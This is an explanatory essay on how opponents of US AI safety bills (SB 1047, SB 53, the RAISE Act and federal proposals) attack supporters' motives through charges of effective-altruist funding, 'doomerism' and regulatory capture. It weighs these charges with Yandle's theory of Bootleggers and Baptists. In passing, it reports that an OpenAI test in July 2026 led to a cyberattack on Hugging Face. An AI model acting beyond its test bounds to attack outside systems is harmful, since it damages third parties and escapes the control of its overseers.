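# Attacks on the motives of AI safety bills' supporters: effective altruists, "doomers" and regulatory capture

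## The bills, their sponsors and the fight over them

An AI safety bill aims to prevent severe harm, such as a biological weapon attack or the loss of a power grid, by placing duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Legislators call these "frontier models" and usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. California took up the first prominent such bill in 2024. New York and Illinois followed, and by the end of 2026 members of Congress had proposed several of their own.

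Many opponents have argued about what these bills would do, but others have argued about the people behind them. These opponents have said that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, paid for the bills. They have called the advocates "doomers", a mostly hostile word for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe. They have also accused a leading AI company of wanting the rules in order to hold back its rivals. This is a charge of regulatory capture, which means regulation that serves an industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. An attack on motives is an argument against a bill based on who supports it and why, instead of on its contents.

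### State bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill applied to AI models above a set level of training computation and cost. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely, a requirement soon nicknamed the "kill switch". The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and let the attorney general sue. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

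Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law mainly requires disclosure from the largest developers, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and must report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

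Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53, and signed it in December 2025. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Bores was by then running for Congress, which made him a target in a way that Wiener had not been in 2024.

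Illinois has since joined them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists all three states as having enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Neither law revived the shutdown duty from SB 1047.

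The strictest state bills have failed, and the ones that became law mostly require what large developers were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, found the same. Opponents may have worn down the strong bills, or the leading companies may have ended up with rules that require little change from them, but the outcome alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

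### Federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the oldest of the main federal proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy to collect data on dangers such as loss of control over an AI system. According to the news site PYMNTS, the bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until it met the program's criteria. The bill was still waiting for a vote a year later, when the two senators pressed their leaders to hold one, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

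The main bill in the House has been the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a much larger discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes duties that increase with the developer's size: risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. One cosponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, stressed that the bill would apply to only a handful of companies and leave startups alone.

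Two events then raised the pressure on Congress. In July an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. People with knowledge of the talks said his resignation was the main impetus for a bill that three senators had begun to negotiate: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the terms from a Reuters report. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.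 As of mid-September the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a smaller bill that would require companies to include a shutdown mechanism that a human can activate. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a similar idea, under which companies, not the government, would control the switch. He planned to seek unanimous consent for it, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible".

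He was right about the calendar. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day.

The strongest proposals came after the election. On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter that welcomes such bills, describes the act's main provisions. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could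 block a release. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could limit how fast a developer's models improve, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal partner. Hashim and colleagues judged it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

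Congress has passed none of these bills. Those formally introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control.

### The push to override state laws

While some legislators were writing safety bills, others were trying to use preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, to stop states from enforcing theirs. Supporters of preemption say a company cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model, and that differing state laws slow American firms in a race with China. Critics answer that in the US, only states have enacted such rules, so overriding them before Congress acts would leave nothing in their place.

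The first serious attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that House Republicans put into their budget bill in May 2025, included no federal safety duties. Cruz championed a version of it in the Senate, which voted almost unanimously that summer to remove it, as Mollenkamp recounted in *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When that effort failed too, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress.

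The 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would have required large developers to write risk plans before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

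In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would preempt so much state law. The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act, according to a congressional release on the site Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safety rules, still objected to the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and added that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

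By December the terms had changed again, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would preempt stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

This history makes it hard to infer people's motives from their support for "AI safety legislation" in 2026 without knowing which bill, and which version, they supported. Someone who wanted strict rules for AI developers could reasonably have opposed the main federal safety bill of that summer, and a company that wanted to get rid of state laws could reasonably have backed it.

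### The main camps

The most consistent supporters of the bills are AI safety nonprofits. Three advocacy groups formally sponsored SB 1047, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit. Several of the nonprofits that support the bills have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. In the late 2000s, the movement focused on giving to the charities that save the most lives per dollar, such as those that hand out malaria nets. Part of it later prioritized catastrophic risks from AI. Its largest funder in that field is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

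Concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, drives much of this giving. People other than effective altruists share that concern, and supporting the bills does not require it. The threshold for critical harm in SB 1047 was far below extinction, and a person who thinks talk of extinction is absurd can still want a company to report that its model has helped someone attack a hospital.

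The leading AI companies have always been divided over these bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 outright the next year. OpenAI's position has shifted the most. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, announced that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, LaCasse reported.

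Venture investors, led by the firm Andreessen Horowitz, have been the most consistent opponents. They say that safety duties burden the startups they fund more than they burden large companies. Open-source developers often side with them. They publish their models for anyone to download and alter, and they cannot recall a copy once it is out, so a rule that holds the original developer responsible for later misuse is especially burdensome for them. Unions have mostly focused on jobs and creative work. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, while labor groups fought the 2026 House draft.

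Since 2025 some of these camps have also spent money on elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they help. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others funded Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 to oppose strict AI regulation. On the other side, Public First, a network of political committees partly funded by Anthropic, backs candidates who favor safety rules.

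The Trump administration has taken positions on both sides. For more than its first year, it dismissed the risks and pressed for preemption. Bullock observed that its tone changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Soon afterwards, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Yet in September, Solender reported, Trump wrote on his social network that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX". By December, a White House task force was giving frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

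### Objections to content and attacks on motives

The fight over SB 1047 produced examples of both kinds of argument. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published an essay in *Fortune* against the bill. Li argued that, under the shutdown duty, programmers would hesitate to build on someone else's open model if they feared that its original developer might have to switch it off. This objection is about the bill's content, so anyone can check it against the text. Wiener had already amended the bill so that the duty covered only models under the developer's own control, which addresses much of Li's worry about downloaded copies. The amendment does not address her separate complaint that developers could be liable for what others did with their models.

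Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made a different argument in a post on X the same year. He objected to the bill's content, saying it regulated research and development when it should have left them alone. But he also wrote that the whole effort rested on an illusion of existential risk pushed by a handful of "delusional think-tanks". That second objection is an attack on motives in the broad sense, since it treats the people behind the bill as a reason to distrust it, and no amendment could have resolved it.

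One way to distinguish an objection to a bill from an attack on its supporters' motives is to imagine that a legislator with different friends and donors had introduced the same text. Li's objection would still apply, but LeCun's remark about think tanks would not. The same test works on arguments made by the bill's supporters. Li's startup, World Labs, had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against SB 1047. Mentioning that investment gave readers a reason to check Li's argument carefully, but did not show that she was wrong about open models.

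The charge of regulatory capture is harder to classify because it usually combines a claim about content, that a bill's costs fall more heavily on small developers than on large ones, with a claim about motive, that Anthropic supports the bill for that reason. The first claim depends on the bill's text and on the market. Either claim can be true while the other is false, but opponents of the bills have often offered evidence for one as though it proved both.

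## How the three charges work together

Opponents often make all three charges against the same bill. Since 2023 they have joined the charges into one argument, using a theory from the economics of regulation. The theory explains how a person who wants AI development stopped and a company that sells AI might want the same law, even though their interests seem opposed.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

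In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it, and the industries they regulated did not always oppose costly rules. Some industry representatives feared that he would get the rules repealed.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, also supported them because the laws removed their legal competitors on that day. Both groups gained, and regulators were content because the law was easy to administer.

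Yandle returned to the theory in 1999 in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that social regulation lasts when two distinct groups demand it. The "Baptists" make the public case, and the "bootleggers" put some of their expected profits into politics. He thought neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions were enough on their own.

Yandle also stressed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want less competition without less drinking, so they would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. His best example is a 1977 clean-air law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that removes pollution from smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did eastern US producers of dirtier coal, because cleaner western coal had lost much of its advantage.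 Yandle listed signs of such an alliance, including stricter requirements for new firms than for existing ones and rules that dictate a particular technology.

The theory is about why a rule passes and survives, not whether the rule is good. A Sunday closing law could both enrich bootleggers and reduce drunkenness, and someone deciding whether to keep it would need to know the size of both effects.

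### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, brought the theory into the AI debate in June 2023, eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described a "moral panic" about AI and sorted the people calling for regulation into Yandle's two groups.

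His Baptists were the "true believers" in existential risk, whom he considered sincere but not rational. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from startups and open-source developers. He wrote that any Baptist who received a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger, and he named universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets as sources of this money. Later in the essay he called AI risk a cult with wealthy donors, who until recently had included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

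Andreessen's essay makes all three charges, and each covers people the others would miss. The charge of regulatory capture does not fit a professor with no stake in an AI company, but an opponent can call the professor a doomer. If the professor is too measured for that label, the opponent can point to a grant from a donor who worries about AI. The essay's evidence for this last charge was thin. In notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs pointed out that one of its links, offered as an example of people paid to attack AI, led to work by Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

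Andreessen changed Yandle's theory in two ways. He described the Baptists as irrational, whereas Yandle required only that they make a moral case. He also said that the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong, although both groups gain in Yandle's original example. His evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported after the financial crisis. He said the big banks had co-opted it, citing how much larger they had become. But the banks could have grown for other reasons, and the banking system could be safer even though they are larger.

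Andreessen also wrote that attacking motives was not enough and that the arguments deserved an answer on their merits. He argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, that people control it, and that existing laws already forbid most of the harm that criminals could do with it. Evidence can support or undermine these claims. For example, the attack on Hugging Face that came out of an OpenAI test in July 2026 counts against the claim that people control AI.

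Yandle himself applied the theory to AI the following year in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, where he was more cautious about motives. He wrote that Altman's appeal for regulation might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but that it also made Altman a potential bootlegger, because OpenAI could help set standards that everyone else would have to meet. He named Microsoft and Google, which had also asked for regulation, as other possible bootleggers.

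### The argument step by step

Few opponents set out the whole argument. Written in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone who supports the bill is either a believer, who has an irrational fear of AI, or a profiteer, who expects to gain from regulation.
2. A believer's fears are not evidence that AI is dangerous.
3. A profiteer's warnings are not evidence either, because the profiteer would give them whether or not they were true.
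4. So the support for the bill gives no reason to think that it is needed.
5. When believers and profiteers support the same bill, the profiteers get what they want, which is protection from competition.
6. So the bill will protect leading companies and will not make the public safer.
7. So the bill is bad.

The first four steps are only about the supporters. If they were sound, a legislator should ignore the endorsements and read the bill. Step 5 makes a claim about what the bill will do, but bases it on a general pattern of politics rather than on the bill's text. Yandle would have looked at the details at this point.

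Some evidence supports the general pattern of regulation favoring established companies over new ones. In Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), Nick Gillespie recalled Mark Zuckerberg saying in 2018 that a large company like Facebook has the resources to comply with added rules, while a new company might struggle. A conservative newspaper column, The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years.

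Both examples depend on the kind of rules involved. Zuckerberg was talking about rules that apply to small companies as well as large ones, and the board had the power to decide who could enter the market. SB 53 gives no agency that power, and its main duties apply only to the largest developers. The licensing system in Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to the airline case, so the comparison gives more reason to worry about that bill.

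In a May 2026 Washington Examiner article, *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI*, Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, accused Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" on newer companies. He quoted a similar accusation by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Decker said the legislation Anthropic endorsed would add liability costs and disclosure duties, but he did not name a bill or say which companies would bear those costs.

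An opponent could fix step 5 by identifying a clause that would keep rivals out of the market. That would be a serious objection to the bill's content, but it wouldn't depend on the first four steps. Step 6 would still need more evidence, because a bill can help a leading company and also reduce a danger. Andreessen himself granted that the Baptists might be right about the danger.

### Do the charges contradict each other?

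One objection to the combined argument is that believers and AI companies want opposite things, so it seems strange to accuse them of running the same campaign.

Supporters of AI safety bills do disagree with each other. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended it as a translation of the company's published proposals into legislative language. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the company seemed content with a compromise that he would reject even if its terms were good. By Andreessen's definitions, Mowshowitz would be a Baptist and Anthropic the bootlegger whose bill he refuses to support.

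Yandle's theory provides a good reply to the general objection: a coalition does not need a shared aim. Baptists wanted people to stop drinking and bootleggers wanted to sell them drink, yet both supported Sunday closing. The economist Lynne Kiesling writes in *The Continuing Relevance of the Bootlegger-And-Baptist Model* that groups with "seemingly incongruent values" can come together to pass a regulation that meets both groups' objectives. They do not have to conspire, either. R Street, a free-market think tank, says such alliances "need not be cynical".

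But this reply only works if both groups support the same rule, so opponents have to make the case for each bill separately. The case is fairly weak for SB 1047, which most of the leading AI companies opposed, and stronger for SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. SB 53 became law while SB 1047 did not, which is consistent with the idea that a lasting rule needs commercial support. However, SB 53 was a much milder bill, which could explain both why Anthropic endorsed it and why the governor signed it.

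The charges also call for different responses. If supporters are sincere but wrong about the danger, the answer is better evidence about AI. If a company supports a bill because one clause would hurt its rivals, the answer is to amend the clause. An opponent who makes both charges but proposes neither more research nor an amendment has not explained why the bill should fail.

### Could anything count against the argument?

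A second objection is that the division into believers and profiteers may be impossible to disprove. It counts supporters as profiteers if they stand to gain money or are paid to work on AI risk, and as believers otherwise. If every possible supporter fits one of these categories, the fact that a bill's supporters do is not evidence about the bill.

Yandle came close to admitting this about his own theory. He wrote in 1999 that once someone explains it, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". He thought this unsurprising, because political action always serves some interest group and politicians have to appeal to popular values. But if nearly every law has both kinds of supporter, good laws have them too. Andreessen complained that people worried about AI could not say what would falsify their hypothesis, but his account of their motives is open to the same objection.

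The division becomes testable if "believer" means only a person who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. By that definition it is false, because the bills have also had supporters with other concerns, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the journalist Garrison Lovely described at least three sides to the debate over existential risk: people who fear advanced AI, people who want it as soon as possible, and people who doubt that it is coming soon and care more about the harm AI does today. People on the third side can also support a safety bill.

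An opponent could instead define "believer" broadly, as anyone who sincerely thinks the bill would do good. Every supporter would then fit, but step 2 would fail, because there is no reason to dismiss everyone who is sincere. The argument works only if "believer" has the broad meaning in step 1 and the narrow one in step 2.

The charge against companies is easier to test. If a company supports a bill to burden small rivals, it should lose interest when the bill exempts them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though the bill's main duties fall on the largest developers, which counts against that version of the charge. Anthropic might still have hoped to burden other large developers, but an opponent who thinks so would need to show which of the law's duties burden those developers more than they burden Anthropic.

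### The same argument against the bills' opponents

Yandle's two groups are just as easy to find among people who oppose AI safety bills. Susan Dudley, a former federal regulatory official, applied his theory to the deregulatory politics of the first Trump administration in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). She found that the pattern is universal, although the moral arguments that succeed vary with the administration.

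In the AI debate, the opponents' Baptists are those who think slowing AI down would be morally wrong or would hand the lead to China. Andreessen makes both arguments. He called developing AI a "moral obligation" to our children. In another manifesto, he complained that people "are told to denounce our birthright", by which he meant human intelligence and control over nature. The bootleggers are the investors and companies that would save money if a bill failed or Congress overrode state laws.

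Andreessen also belongs in this second group, since his firm invests in AI companies. He ended his 2023 essay by saying he was thrilled to back the engineers who build AI. Ben Thompson, who interviewed him for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, said he mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", or promote their own investments. Jacobs objected that Andreessen had questioned everyone's motives but his own.

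None of this shows that Andreessen is wrong about AI. Arguing that SB 1047 was good because every opponent was a believer or a profiteer would repeat the mistake in the argument against it, which is to judge the bill by people's motives instead of by what it required.

### The version from the left

By September 2026, critics on the left were also accusing AI companies of using safety to serve themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down and suggested letting the largest companies coordinate how to do it. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the reaction to Coxon's resignation a "mass panic" and the companies' plans for a joint standards body "cartelization". They suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money.

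Critics on the right said much the same that week. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending they needed relief from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". The next month, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), in the left-leaning *Washington Monthly*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

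The complaint about antitrust is partly about motives, but an exemption that let competitors agree on how fast to develop their products would restrict competition no matter who asked for it. The complaint does not apply to the duties in a law like SB 53, because they do not need such an exemption.

The critics also drew different conclusions from the same suspicion that AI companies were acting in their own interest. Decker wanted the government to leave AI to the market. Wimbish and Dayen thought it should use the laws it already had. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The suspicion is compatible with all three positions, so it is not a reason to prefer one over the others. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argued that talk about motives could even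 help the companies, because technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their businesses.

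## The charge that effective-altruist donors are behind the bills

Anyone can check much of the charge about donors, because large foundations publish their grants, American nonprofits file tax returns, and legislative records in California name the outside groups that sponsor a bill. The difficulty is that the charge contains five claims, and opponents have often proved one and then written as though they had proved the rest:

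1. Donors linked to effective altruism fund AI safety groups.
2. Those groups sponsored or drafted the bills.
3. The donors directed what the bills said.
4. The donors paid or controlled legislators.
5. The donors manufactured public concern about AI.

### How the charge developed

Politico published an early, detailed version of the charge in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy had also directly given Georgetown's Center for Security and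 Emerging Technology, a think tank, $97 million in two grants. It gave another think tank, RAND, $15.5 million in the spring of 2023, about two thirds of which was for biosecurity.

The AI researchers who criticized the donors in that article wanted Congress to do more about the technology already in use. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that the influence was "all kind of hidden". Fortune (2023) retold the story and described a group "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon named its fellows on its website.

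When the charge reached California the next year, most of the people making it wanted fewer rules. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of SB 1047's supporters, according to Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, made the charge most fully in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published on the technology site Pirate Wires. He argued that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years and had in effect written his bill. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, accused Wiener of promoting a bill "that serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors".

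Critics first blamed the donors for keeping Congress from regulating and then for bringing regulation about. Both charges could be true, since a donor can crowd out one kind of rule while promoting another. But Raji and Ball would have disagreed about what legislators should do without the donors' influence.

In November 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. By September 2026 the Defense Department was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*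 (Forlini, 2026). The next month *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative *Stanford Review*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

### Money and authorship in SB 1047

Donors linked to effective altruism do fund AI safety groups, and Open Philanthropy has done so openly. The most relevant recipient for SB 1047 is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the research nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. Bordelon reported a grant of $5.2 million in late 2022, and Open Philanthropy's grants database lists a second general grant of about $4 million in 2023. Ball put the total at nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to the center for help. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic* that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the center's funds.

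These were grants to a charity, and American charities may do only limited lobbying. A separate body, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbied for SB 1047 and was one of its sponsors. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, said the center had set it up after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". The grants to the center were not grants for the bill, but they helped build the reputation that brought those inquiries, so the donor is still relevant.

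The claim that a funded group helped write SB 1047 is also sound. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that proposes or helps develop it and then campaigns for it, while the legislator who introduces it is called its author. Unions, business associations and cities all sponsor bills. Ball called Hendrycks the "intellectual driving force" behind SB 1047 and wrote that he and the center had drafted it "in all but name". The evidence in Ball's article is the center's role as a co-sponsor and Calvin's remark about the inquiries, which show close involvement but not who wrote which clause. Calvin's remark also suggests that Wiener was looking for help with AI policy before the action fund existed, which makes it less likely that the group recruited him to carry its bill.

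Hendrycks also had a personal stake in the bill, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that might have sold services to companies the bill covered. He in turn attacked the motives of the bill's opponents, telling Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably object to it "irrespective of its content", but this did not answer the investors' objections.

The other two sponsors had different origins. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in 2020 as a high school student, to fight a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of risk-assessment algorithms in bail decisions. The group has since taken money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, so it is not independent of AI safety donors. Economic Security California Action came from a campaign for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power.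 Chris Hughes, who co-founded that campaign, also co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz, but his giving has little to do with effective altruism.

Ball's claim that "almost all other relevant parties" outside effective altruism opposed the bill is hard to accept given its supporters, who included SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a group that works to elect women. Elon Musk also backed the bill, even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI. Musk has given money to AI safety research, but he did not need a grant from Moskovitz.

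Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill. Bengio's institute in Montreal had received an Open Philanthropy grant for safety research in 2017. Hinton had left a well-paid job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Even if the grant influenced Bengio, it would not explain Hinton's support.

### Did the donors direct the text?

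To show that donors directed a bill's text, an opponent would need evidence such as a grant agreement calling for a particular clause, or messages in which a donor's staff told a sponsor what to change. Ball and From the New World offered no such evidence.

The closest the earlier reporting comes to supporting the charge is an episode involving a different proposal. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Bordelon described as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received its $5.5 million grant for work on advanced AI the same month. A RAND spokesperson said that Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished,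 and that the think tank's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. Alstott was lobbying discreetly for a policy while working at a funded institution, but the episode doesn't show that the funder asked him to.

A donor can also influence policy without giving orders, by funding groups that already agree with it and whose proposals will therefore tend to suit it. This is a more believable account of Open Philanthropy's influence than one in which it dictated clauses, and it applies equally to the investors and companies that fund think tanks on the other side. Several groups that give a legislator the same advice may have the same funder, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

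SB 1047 was also less strict than what the donors' supposed agents had asked for. Ball wrote that CAIS had proposed stringent rules a few months earlier for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. SB 1047 set the threshold a thousand times higher, at 10^26 operations, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The difference suggests that the center did not write the bill simply to match its own preferences.

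Amendments in August 2024 weakened the bill further. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that Wiener had taken advice from safety groups, academics, startups and developers, including Anthropic. The attorney general could no longer sue a developer for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened, and the plan for a new state division to oversee the companies was gone. From the New World objected that the division had survived as the Board of Frontier Models. It had a point, but it also conceded that the changes had "genuinely improved" parts of the bill.

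This does not prove that donors had no say. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, whose requests shaped the amendments, and an opponent could argue that the same network was on both sides of the negotiation. But the changes to the text cannot be evidence against that claim, because it fits a strict bill as well as a weakened one.

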